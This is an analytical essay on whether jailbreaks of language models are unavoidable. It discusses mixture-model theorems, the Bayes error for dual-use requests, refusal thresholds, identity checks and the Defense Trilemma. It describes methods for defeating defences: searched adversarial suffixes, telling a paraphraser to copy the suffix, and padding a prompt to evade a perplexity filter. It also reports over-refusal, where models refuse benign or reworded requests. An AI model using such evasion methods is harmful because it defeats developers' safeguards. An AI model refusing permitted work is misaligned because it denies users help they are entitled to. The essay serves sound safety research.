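LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect*, a short reference page, counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect, including the role-play prompt DAN. These jailbreaks show that prompts can bring out a rule-breaking character, but not that safety training made this easier. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, disputes that training has this effect for simple properties, arguing that if a property and its opposite are both already in the training data, training for one needn't make the other easier to reach.

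In the most direct measurements, Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* was five times as large for a chat model as for a model without chat training on two behaviours, so each adversarial sentence had more effect. But chat training also lowers the prior, *α*, which increases the number of sentences an attack needs. If it raised ln(1/*α*) from 4 to 20, for example, the two changes would cancel and the attack would need as many sentences as before. Wolf and colleagues leave open which effect is larger in general.

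### Every output from some input

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove, without using components, that for almost all parameter settings of a GPT-style transformer, every output of the network has some input that produces it.

The proof relies on each layer adding a correction to its input, which a normalising step keeps within a fixed size. Suppose a layer works on a single number and its correction never exceeds 5 in either direction. An input of 95 then gives an output of at most 100, and an input of 105 gives at least 100. The output changes continuously with the input, so some input from 95 to 105 gives exactly 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to lists of numbers, and the result still holds when layers are stacked.

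Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorem does not directly apply to ordinary prompts, because the attacker controls the input embeddings directly instead of typing text. They did find embeddings that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that it could not have seen in training.

Like the proofs of universal computation, the result matters less for extracting secrets, because an attacker has to know the secret before they can look for an input that produces it. Knowing part of the output can still help, because an attacker can look for an input that makes the model open its reply eagerly, as in *Jailbroken*. Jiang and Haghtalab consider robots a more serious case, because an attacker may know exactly which dangerous movement they want.

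### Short prompts and outside safeguards

The attack in Wolf and colleagues' theorem needs a prompt of at least a certain length, so limiting prompt length is a defence. This doesn't help much for a general assistant that can read a million tokens, which is enough for tens of thousands of sentences. But the library could limit each question to thirty words and lose little.

An attacker might spread the prompt over a conversation instead. Wolf and colleagues prove that this can work, but the model's refusals then count as evidence for the well-behaved component, and the attacker has to outweigh them. Safety instructions at the start of the prompt have a similar effect. With the values measured for Llama 2, each sentence of instructions adds about one and a half sentences to the length at which the theorem guarantees success.

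A developer could also generate several answers and send the user the best one. Choosing among *n* answers adds only ln(*n*)/*β* sentences to the attack. If *β* is 0.1 nats per sentence, choosing among 100 answers adds about 46 sentences. This result assumes the system must send one of the answers. If it can refuse when all of them are bad, the attack is no longer guaranteed to work.

The existence claim is about the complete system, but the theorem covers only the model and, in this last case, a very simple safeguard. In the mixture model, a prompt can raise the ill-behaved component from a prior of one in a million to even odds only if it is about a million times as likely under that component as under the well-behaved one. A filter that could calculate this ratio would catch every such prompt. It would also block at most about one in a million texts written by the well-behaved component,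 because texts that favour the wrong component so strongly are necessarily rare.

Real users don't write exactly as the well-behaved component does, and nobody can calculate the ratio exactly. Wolf and colleagues' fine-tuned substitutes for the two components sorted sentences into good and bad behaviour, typically with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but that is much less accurate than one error in a million.

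## Can danger be read off the text of a request?

The text of many requests doesn't determine whether they are dangerous, because the danger depends on what the person asking will do with the answer. For these requests, no true line separates the dangerous from the safe. The wider argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable depends on there being such a line, and on training giving a model an imperfect copy of it. Wolf and colleagues make a similar assumption about sentences, that each one has a true score for good or bad behaviour.

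### The same words from different people

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives two possible motives for the same question. A notary preparing for a signing might ask "What documents are needed to verify someone's identity?", but so might someone who plans to impersonate another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in repairing a program or attacking one.

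Experts have the same difficulty. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists helped sort 150 requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups. The decision often depended on whether the person asking had permission to test the system, and that information wasn't in the request.

Suppose 1,000 readers ask the library's assistant how the clues in chapter three point to the culprit, and 300 of them haven't finished the book. An assistant that sees only the text can't tell them apart. It makes 300 mistakes if it answers everyone and 700 if it refuses everyone. Tossing a coin for each reader gives about 500 mistakes, and no other mix of answering and refusing averages fewer than 300.

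More generally, let *q*(*x*) be the share of people sending the text *x* who have a harmful purpose. The lowest error rate that any rule can reach by reading the text alone is the average, over all the requests people send, of

min(*q*(*x*), 1 − *q*(*x*)).

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. It is above zero whenever the same text comes from both kinds of people, and even a classifier that used the exact value of *q*(*x*) for every text would make these mistakes. More training data or a larger network can bring a classifier's error closer to this minimum but not below it.

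For dual-use requests, the step in the argument about misclassification is correct, but not for the usual reason, which is that the input space is large and continuous. The library's assistant would make the same 300 mistakes even if the question about chapter three were the only message anyone could send.

### When to refuse

Counting mistakes treats a spoiled novel and a lost answer as equally bad. To weigh them properly, let *H* be the harm from answering a malicious person, *B* the value of the help that an innocent person loses through a refusal, and *q* the malicious share. Answering everyone costs *qH* per request on average, and refusing everyone costs (1 − *q*)*B*. Refusing is therefore better when

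*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

If one person in 10,000 is malicious, the system should refuse only if *H* is more than 9,999 times *B*. If one in a million is malicious, the threshold is 999,999 times *B*. *H* should include only the harm the answer adds, so it is small for information already in a school textbook.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, similarly suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best single response to all of them, since its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most of the users are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can explain what not to mix. Anthropic also expects some tasks to be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if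 only one user in a million could do harm with them. It would allow other tasks even if most of the people asking wanted to do harm, because the possible harm is slight or the benefit to everyone else is large.

Wording still provides evidence about purpose. Anthropic contrasts "How do I whittle a knife?" with a version in which the user adds that the knife is for killing his sister. The addition puts *q* close to 1. But an attacker can choose the wording. If 99,990 innocent people phrase a question blandly and ten attackers copy them, *q* for the bland phrasing rises from zero to one in 10,000, and nobody can tell the ten from the rest by reading the text. Similarly, an unsupported claim such as "I am a doctor" is evidence only to the extent that liars make it less often than doctors do.

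The rule also depends on numbers that nobody has. Developers can only guess how many of the people asking about a virus want to release one, and a tenfold error in *q* changes the threshold for *H* about tenfold. This uncertainty is one reason to add a safety margin. If *q* is one in 10,000 and *H* is 20,000 times *B*, the rule requires the model to refuse, even though 9,999 out of every 10,000 people it turns away are innocent.

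### Answering in part

A system has more choices than answering fully or refusing. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) argues that when the text of a request hides the user's purpose, a limited explanation may still be both safe and useful.

With the numbers above, a full answer does 2*B* of harm per request on average, and a refusal loses about 1*B* of help. Suppose a partial answer keeps 80 per cent of the help and gives a malicious user 1 per cent of the harmful benefit. It loses 0.2*B* of help and does 0.02*B* of harm, and the total of 0.22*B* is much lower than the loss from either a full answer or a refusal.

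*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, then refused when the same question was worded slightly more bluntly. Ordinary refusal training had taught o3 to judge the user's intent. OpenAI now trains its models by scoring their answers instead. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer follows the safety rules, and another, *h*, measures how much it helps, including by suggesting a safer alternative. Both run from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is *h* × *s*, so an answer that clearly breaks the rules earns nothing however helpful it is.

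The researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The one trained on the new reward gave safer answers to dual-use requests, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. Among released models, GPT-5 answered dual-use requests safely 9 percentage points more often than o3, though the two models differed in many other ways. GPT-5's failures were also milder. Of its unsafe answers to risky biology questions, 14.7 per cent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3.

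However, a vague answer is not always safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When a model answered a dual-use request in general terms, an automated judge rated the answer unsafe 58 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the model answered directly. An outline can still reveal where a system is weak. When a model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail, the judge rated the answer unsafe only 19 per cent of the time.

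They also wrote each dual-use request in five ways. On average, models gave safe answers to all five versions in 53 per cent of cases, unsafe answers to all five in 21 per cent, and mixed answers in 25 per cent. Missing information can't explain the mixed results, since all five versions meant the same thing. When the researchers showed models the requests again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, some, notably GPT-5.4, often identified limited help or refusal as the right response to requests they had answered unsafely. Better training could remove these mistakes.

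### A ban with no grey area

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) divide defense against jailbreaks into two steps. A developer has to define which outputs are unsafe, then enforce that definition by training the model, screening or altering prompts, or checking answers. An attacker can exploit a gap in the definition or a weakness in its enforcement.

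One study tested only whether a definition of unsafe output can be enforced, so it used one that requires no judgement: an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". The study trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid the word, using questions that would normally elicit it, such as what colour red and blue make. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question.

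The researchers then attacked the models with full access to their weights. A program searched for a string of characters that, when added to a question, would make the model begin its answer with "Purple". With these strings added, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5 per cent of the time. Further training against ten such strings gave complete protection from new strings made in the same way. But when the program searched again using the retrained models, they avoided the word only between 0 and 8.7 per cent of the time.

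Defences that acted on the prompt also failed. One used ChatGPT to paraphrase each question, which should have destroyed any added string, so the researchers included an instruction to repeat the string exactly. Another measured how unnatural the prompt looked, and they defeated it by starting the prompt with five copies of an ordinary paragraph about a man buying groceries. A third showed the model examples of refusals first. The most successful pairing of defence and model avoided the word 37.5 per cent of the time against attacks designed for it.

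Checking the answer did work, because a program that searches the finished text for "purple" and blocks any match cannot miss the word. Learned refusals can therefore fail even where a perfect one-line rule exists, and a safeguard outside the model can enforce that rule without error. The experiment used small models whose internals were fully visible to the attacker, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a current product.

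The filter succeeds only because the definition is literal. Someone who wanted the idea without the word could ask for "the colour of an aubergine". Kim and colleagues found that definitions in real use have serious faults too. When they filtered models' answers with a toxicity benchmark's own scoring tool, measured toxicity fell to zero, but only because the filter and the test shared a definition. A classifier from another benchmark, used as a filter, rejected 64.3 per cent of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

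Dual-use requests cause a deeper problem for definitions of harmful output. Kim and colleagues deliberately considered only text that is harmful whatever the prompt. The list of identity documents is harmless if the notary gets it but harmful if the impersonator does, so no set of forbidden outputs can be right for both.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

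Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. Nothing in that text is malicious, and the model that writes it never sees the attachment. A developer could prevent this use only by stopping the model from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be where the harm happens, for example in scanners that check incoming mail for dangerous links.

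They distinguish this kind of misuse from jailbreaks, which they call "potentially fixable". If a developer has decided that a model may write ordinary business emails for anyone, a criminal who asks for one gets harmful help without bypassing any safeguard. A perfect defence against jailbreaks wouldn't prevent this misuse, and the misuse doesn't prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable. It becomes a jailbreak only if the developer meant to withhold the email from criminals, which a model that reads only the request can't do.

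Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whoever asks for it, and that training models to refuse it is important. Many developers also refuse all requests for intimate images of adults, even though a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a worthwhile trade. In the decision rule, *B* is small enough compared with *H* to justify many false refusals.

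The same reasoning limits their argument about biology. They are right that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of giving none to bioterrorists, but a developer who refuses only the few requests with the largest *H* may prevent much of the harm while withholding little legitimate help. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to the essay's title on similar grounds, arguing that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful.

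### Harm made from harmless parts

The information needed to tell whether a request is dangerous is sometimes in the user's other requests. For example, a reader can identify the murderer in a mystery novel by asking about each suspect separately. A harmful project may likewise consist of ordinary tasks that thousands of innocent people also ask about, so a classifier that judges one message at a time could label every message correctly and still let the whole project through.

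A developer should therefore classify the account as well as the request. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is 1.1 times as likely as an innocent one to send each request in an account's history. A single request hardly changes the odds. But if the requests count as independent evidence, the odds that the user is malicious are about even after 97 requests and 99 to 1 after 145. Evidence accumulates in the same way in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, but there it helps the attacker.

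Narayanan and Kapoor also expect better results from reviewing accounts because analysts can take their time and may be able to connect an account with an attack that has already happened. Companies do act against accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, lets the company warn users or limit, suspend or close their accounts, but a blocked answer doesn't by itself count as a violation.

Account review often happens after the model has answered, which is too late if one answer is enough to cause the harm. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts or companies so that nobody sees the whole pattern. And some innocent people, such as virologists and security testers, send the same sort of requests that an attacker would.

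### Finding out who is asking

A developer can get more information by checking identities or, as Goertzel suggests for code, by asking for proof of ownership. He argues that the prompt alone can't establish who is asking, because the prompt may be the attack.

OpenAI began a programme of this kind for cybersecurity in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, on the principle that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets access.

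The same request can get different responses depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* gives the example of a user who asks for code that demonstrates a published software flaw. The standard service blocks the request or offers safer help, while a verified defender gets the code. If that defender then asks to try the attack on a live system, the request fails. It succeeds only with a more permissive model that OpenAI reserves for a smaller group.

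Suppose a million people send the same request, 100 of them are malicious, and *H* is again 20,000 times *B*. Without checks, the best policy is to refuse everyone, which forgoes 999,900*B* of help. Now suppose half of the innocent people pass an identity check, along with one of the malicious ones. Answering those who pass leads to 20,000*B* of harm, and refusing the others forgoes 499,950*B* of help. The total loss falls by almost half, without any improvement in the text classifier.

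The check provides information only to the extent that malicious people pass it less often than innocent ones. Criminals can steal a verified account, which is why OpenAI requires stronger login security from members of its programme. A real security professional may also intend harm. On *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for the programme's successor, OpenAI asks for identification and a professional use, and states that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

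Checks also exclude people with good reasons to ask but no credentials, such as a student who looks for software flaws as a hobby. They also require users to give up some privacy. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it then knows less about who is asking and why.

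## Does a continuous input space force mistakes?

Suppose that every request has a correct label, harmless or dangerous, that depends only on its text. This leaves out dual-use requests, on which any system that reads only the text must make mistakes. For all other requests, the argument relies on a claim about geometry, that a learned boundary in a continuous space of inputs always misclassifies something. Three different statements can stand behind that claim:

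- A continuous score that is below a threshold for some inputs and above it for others equals the threshold somewhere.
- The learned boundary differs from the true one somewhere.
- The system answers some dangerous request.

The statement about scores is a theorem if the space is connected, meaning all in one piece. But the theorem does not imply that the learned boundary is wrong, and even if the boundary is wrong, the model may not answer a dangerous request.

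Suppose readers' questions to the library's assistant lie on a line from 0 to 1, according to how much of the ending a straight answer would give away, and anything above 0.5 is a spoiler. An assistant that refuses everything above 0.5 and answers the rest makes no mistakes, even though there is a question at exactly 0.5. If it instead refuses everything above 0.4, all its mistakes are false refusals. Spoilers get through only if the boundary is above 0.5.

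A learner has to estimate the boundary from examples, and on a continuous line its estimate will almost never be exactly right. Suppose it sees 1,000 correctly labelled questions, spread at random along the line, and puts its boundary halfway between the highest harmless one and the lowest spoiler. On average the boundary will be off by about 0.0005, so the assistant will misjudge about one question in 2,000. If the library then lowers the boundary by 0.01, the chance that any spoiler gets through is about one in a billion, but the assistant will wrongly refuse about 1 per cent of all questions. Covering a space with thousands of dimensions takes far more examples than covering a line, but that difficulty comes from the number of dimensions, not from continuity.

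### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, derive an impossibility result from continuity itself. It concerns wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. The definitions are:

- *X* is the space of prompts, and *f*(*x*) is a continuous score for how badly the model behaves when it receives the prompt *x*.
- A prompt is safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold *τ*, unsafe if it is above *τ*, and on the boundary if it equals *τ*.
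- A wrapper *D* turns each prompt *x* into another prompt *D*(*x*). It is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- *D* is utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- *D* is complete if *f*(*D*(*x*)) is below *τ* for every prompt.

The theorem is that no wrapper can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete if *X* is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. (*X* must also be a Hausdorff space, a mild condition that any space with a notion of distance meets.)

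The line illustrates the proof. If the library's assistant never refuses, then *f*(*x*) = *x*, and *τ* is 0.5. A utility-preserving wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. These prompts approach 0.5, so a continuous wrapper must also leave 0.5 unchanged. Its score is then exactly 0.5, but a complete wrapper needs every score to be below 0.5.

In a general space, the prompts that *D* leaves unchanged form a closed set, so the set contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. The safe region lies inside this set and is open. It is not also closed, because only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed in a connected space. Some sequence of safe prompts therefore approaches a prompt *z* that is not safe. By continuity, *f*(*z*) = *τ*, and *D* leaves *z* unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues extend this result to conversations, where it applies at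 every turn, and to wrappers that rewrite prompts at random, as long as the average score after rewriting varies continuously.

The theorem guarantees only that there is a prompt exactly at the threshold. Suppose the wrapper leaves everything up to 0.5 alone and replaces any higher *x* with 1 − *x*. A question at 0.7 becomes one at 0.3, and "Who killed the colonel?", at 1, becomes a question about the publication date, at 0. This wrapper is continuous and makes every question above 0.5 safe. It fails only on the question at 0.5, and not even there if the library can tolerate a hint of that size. Bhatt and colleagues accept that their theorem is harmless when the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, and advise developers to choose a threshold where it is.

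The result also depends on leaving safe prompts, or at least their scores, unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues describe the impossibility as surviving when the wrapper may change safe scores by up to *ε*, but they prove only that some boundary prompt then ends up with a score of at least *τ* − *ε*, which can be on the safe side. For example, a wrapper could multiply every *x* up to 0.5 by 0.98 and send everything higher to 0.49. It is continuous and complete, and it changes no safe score by more than 0.01.

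In more than one dimension, a continuous wrapper can face a worse problem than the theorem describes. Suppose prompts are spread over a disc, with harmless ones in an outer ring and the most dangerous one at the centre. The wrapper has to leave the ring unchanged and move every prompt inside it to safety. By a consequence of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some prompt must still end up at the centre, just as nobody can clear the middle of a rubber sheet whose edge is glued down without tearing it. This obstacle is serious, but it applies only to continuous wrappers.

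### From a boundary point to an unsafe region

Bhatt and colleagues add assumptions about speed to show that the trouble extends beyond a single point. Suppose that *f* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and that *D* never moves two prompts to more than *K* times their original distance apart. Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz. Since *D* leaves *z* in place, it must leave a prompt at distance *d* from *z* within *Kd* of it. The score after rewriting is therefore at least

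*τ* − *LKd*.

In the example with 1 − *x*, both *L* and *K* are 1. The question at 0.6 is 0.1 from the boundary and ends up at 0.4, the lowest value the bound allows. The bound limits how far below the threshold a wrapper can push prompts near the boundary, but 0.4 is still safe.

They also prove that the prompts scoring between *τ* − *ε* and *τ* fill a band with a volume above zero. With *ε* at 0.1, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.5 on the line. But everything in the band except its upper end was already safe before the wrapper acted, so the band does not consist of failures.

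To prove that a whole region stays strictly unsafe, they need a condition on steepness. Let *ℓ* be the fastest rate at which the score changes between any prompt and its rewritten version. A wrapper moves a prompt at distance *d* from *z* by at most (*K* + 1)*d*, so it lowers the score by at most *ℓ*(*K* + 1)*d*. Any prompt for which

*f*(*x*) > *τ* + *ℓ*(*K* + 1)*d*

therefore stays unsafe, and if there are any such prompts, they fill a region with a volume above zero. They exist if the score rises from *z* in some direction with a slope *G* greater than *ℓ*(*K* + 1).

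This condition never holds on the line, where the score has a slope of 1 everywhere, so *G* and *ℓ* are both 1, and 1 cannot exceed *K* + 1. It also fails in any space if the wrapper moves prompts in the direction in which the score falls fastest. For the condition to hold, the wrapper must move prompts mostly across the slope. For example, if the slope uphill is 5, the slope along the wrapper's path is 1 and *K* is 1, the condition holds because 5 is greater than 2. If *K* is 4 or more, the condition fails and the theorem does not guarantee an unsafe region.

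### Lean and the experiments

Bhatt and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The finished version has 46 files and about 360 theorems, with no steps left out and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. (The code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, by mbhatt1, still lists an older count of 39 files and about 300 theorems.) The conclusions therefore follow from the definitions, but Lean cannot check whether real prompts, models and safeguards fit them.

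The evidence on real models comes mainly from a companion paper by many of the same researchers, *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model rate prompts from 0 to 1 on how indirectly they ask for something and on how much authority they claim. They divided the resulting square into 625 cells and used up to 15,000 queries per tested model to search each cell for the prompt that drew the most harmful answer. Two other models rated the harmfulness of the answers, also from 0 to 1.

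| Model | Cells with a prompt | Cells scoring above 0.5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.50 |

The trilemma does not apply to GPT-5-Mini at a threshold of 0.5, since the search found nothing above that threshold. The theorem concerns whether a wrapper can fix a model that behaves badly on some prompts. It assumes that such prompts exist, so it cannot establish the existence claim, even for a model without a wrapper.

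Bhatt and colleagues estimate from the map that *G* is about 5 and *ℓ* about 1 for Llama-3-8B. They set *K* to 1, so the steepness condition holds. They assume a hypothetical wrapper that moves every unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one. But this wrapper would move prompts straight across the boundary, which is usually the direction in which the score changes fastest, so *ℓ* should be close to *G* and the condition would fail.

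Munshi and colleagues also tested three actual wrappers on Llama-3-8B. Of the cells that had been unsafe, 76.5 per cent were still unsafe with a filter for unnatural text, 70.0 per cent with a program that paraphrases prompts, and 27.3 per cent with one that rewrites them according to a set of principles. They also report that no result violated the Lipschitz bound, but no result could have violated it, because a harm score cannot fall below zero. With their estimates of 6.75 for *L* and at least 13 for *K*, the lower bound on the harm score is about −3 for a prompt just one cell away from the safe region.

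Bhatt and colleagues made new maps to test the theorem about unsafe regions directly. The largest, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, had prompts in 82 cells, 66 of them unsafe. They first tested a wrapper that changes nothing. All 66 cells stayed unsafe, as the theorem predicted, but this result was guaranteed. They then designed a smooth wrapper that moves prompts almost perpendicular (89.5 degrees) to the direction in which the score falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. However, 68 cells were unsafe after this wrapper was applied, so it provided almost no defence.

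Bhatt and colleagues used the same map to simulate discontinuous wrappers, which move prompts across the grid in jumps. When a prompt could move by at most one cell, 55 cells stayed unsafe. With a limit of five cells, three stayed unsafe, and with a limit of eight, none did. These were calculations on a recorded grid, and a program that rewrites real prompts might not be able to make the same moves. But they illustrate how much the impossibility depends on continuity.

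### Why a refusal escapes the theorem

An ordinary refusal is a jump of this kind. Suppose the library's wrapper passes on every question below 0.5 and replaces the rest with a fixed harmless message. It leaves every safe question unchanged, and nothing unsafe reaches the assistant. But it passes on a question at 0.499 and replaces one at 0.5, so it is not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues use this example to show that their theorem needs continuity. On their summary page, also titled *The Defense Trilemma*, they describe a filter that rejects prompts at the boundary as discontinuous.

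The paper acknowledges in *Limitations & Counter-examples* that this leaves out safety training, changes to the model's design, blocklists, yes-or-no classifiers, output filters, combinations of several safeguards, human review, thresholds that vary with the prompt, and any system that can decline to pass a prompt on. These are most of the safeguards developers use. The introduction is less careful, since it names classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure the paper rules out.

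*Formal Framework* defends continuity as a mild requirement that almost identical prompts receive almost the same treatment. It argues that production systems are "effectively continuous" because, for instance, a learned classifier produces a score that varies smoothly. The score may vary smoothly, but a system that blocks everything above a certain score switches abruptly from allowing to blocking. Many rules that people find reasonable also have sharp cutoffs. For example, a pharmacy that sells a medicine only to people 18 or older will refuse someone who turns 18 tomorrow.

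A model can fall outside the theorem and still refuse unreliably. The wrapper in the library example works because it is programmed with the exact boundary, 0.5, whereas a real classifier has to learn its boundary from examples. Its reliability then depends on whether the learned boundary can be right for every request that matters.

### Classes with a gap between them

A boundary does not have to be exactly right if there is a gap between the two classes. Suppose all the harmless questions are at 0.4 or below and all the spoilers are at 0.6 or above. Then any boundary between 0.4 and 0.6 sorts every question correctly.

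A result in topology called Urysohn's lemma extends this to much more complicated shapes. It implies that any two closed sets with no point in common, in any space with a notion of distance, can be separated perfectly by a continuous function. If *A* is the set of harmless requests and *B* the set of dangerous ones, one such function is

*h*(*x*) = dist(*x*, *A*) / (dist(*x*, *A*) + dist(*x*, *B*)),

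where dist is the distance to the nearest member of a set. It equals 0 for every harmless request and 1 for every dangerous one. If the space is connected, *h* must also equal 0.5 somewhere, but only at points that belong to neither class. The threshold points exist, just as the theorem about scores requires, and the classifier still makes no mistakes.

A mistake is therefore possible only if the classes have no gap between them or the learner puts its boundary outside the gap. If the classes touch, the learner can still avoid mistakes, but only by putting the boundary exactly where they meet, which was 0.5 for the original line of questions.

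In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gaps between classes in four standard sets of images. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks on such images typically change no value by more than 0.031. The gaps in the other sets were also at least three times the size of a typical attack, after the researchers excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

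Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that picks the nearer class is always right, even when an attacker moves an image by less than *r*. Networks trained to resist attacks did much worse, which they attribute to the training methods. Adding dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, improved some of the networks. However, they could measure gaps only between the images they had, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs.

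Requests to a chatbot may not separate as cleanly as photographs of cats and lorries. If a reader can keep asking for a slightly bigger hint, the requests range from harmless to spoiler without a gap, and a classifier will very likely get some near the boundary wrong. But where danger increases gradually, the forbidden requests nearest the boundary are also the least dangerous. If the boundary is at 0.5, answering a forbidden request at 0.501 reveals hardly more than answering a permitted one at 0.499. A serious failure requires the learned boundary to be far from the true one in at least one place.

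### Learners that miss the gap

A gap also does not help a learner that fails to use it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that this can happen to networks of any fixed size. They construct classification problems for which, given enough data relative to the size of the network, the following is true with high probability:

- some network of that size labels all the training and test points correctly;
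- every network of that size makes mistakes on slightly altered versions of some of those points, where the alteration can be as small as one likes and changes at most two of the input's numbers;
- a different network, whose size depends on the data, is right about all the points and their immediate surroundings.

Neither more data nor training on attacked examples solves this, because the result covers every network of the chosen size. A good classifier exists, but not among the networks that standard training searches. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the instability can be avoided, but only with a different method of training.

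The problems in the theorem are hard because the guaranteed gap between points shrinks with the fourth power of the amount of data. Ten times as much data can come with a gap 10,000 times smaller. Nobody has shown that dangerous and harmless requests are arranged like this.

The network fails because it learns to rely on a feature that predicts the label very well but that a tiny change can erase. In a related result, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there are problems for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but that number of examples is too small to learn one that is both accurate and robust. The proof uses a feature that always matches the label but is very faint. Similarly, if every spoiler question in the training data came on paper with a barely visible watermark, a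 learner that relied on the watermark would score perfectly on those questions but fail to recognize spoiler questions on plain paper.

These results support a weaker version of the misclassification step, that a learned boundary can misclassify inputs even where a perfect boundary exists. They do not show that it always will, since both papers use classification problems chosen to suit their proofs.

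### Whether prompts form a continuous space

Text is discrete, unlike the continuous space of prompts considered so far. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10^51 different prompts of ten tokens, but that number is finite and there is nothing halfway between one prompt and the next. The trilemma requires a connected space, and a finite set of separate points is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues show that the trilemma can fail in a space that isn't connected, using just two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one is continuous, utility-preserving and complete.

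Embeddings lie in a continuous space, but different prompts almost certainly stay separate there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for nearly all settings of a standard model's parameters, no two prompts lead to the same internal state at the last token. The researchers also compared the states produced by 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no matches. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair were 0.62 apart, hundreds of thousands of times the cut-off for counting two states as the same.

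Text prompts are finitely many separate points in the input space, so a continuous function can give each one its correct label, by the same reasoning as in Urysohn's lemma. Continuity therefore doesn't force mistakes on text. Training may still fail to find such a function, because it covers only a tiny share of the prompts and the model has to generalize to the rest.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) reports strong evidence, in all four open models tested, that tokens do not lie on a smooth surface within the larger space, although many researchers assume they do. The paper also notes that a model effectively operates only on the points that represent tokens, even though it is designed as if the whole surrounding space were usable.

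There is some evidence on the other side. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) found that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 learn to represent sentences as continuous functions over a continuous input space, so they can respond meaningfully to points that correspond to no text. An attacker with a copy of the weights, unlike someone typing into a chat window, can feed a model such points directly, as Jiang and Haghtalab did with GPT-2. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports changes to embeddings that substantially altered a model's representation of a text while the nearest tokens stayed the same.

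### From continuous theory back to text

Bhatt and colleagues connect the continuous theory to text. By the Tietze extension theorem, any finite set of observed scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. If the observations include a safe prompt and an unsafe one, the trilemma applies to this function. But the boundary point it guarantees may lie in the part added by the extension. If the only two real questions are at 0.2 and 0.8, the extended score passes through 0.5 somewhere between them, at a point that matches no real question.

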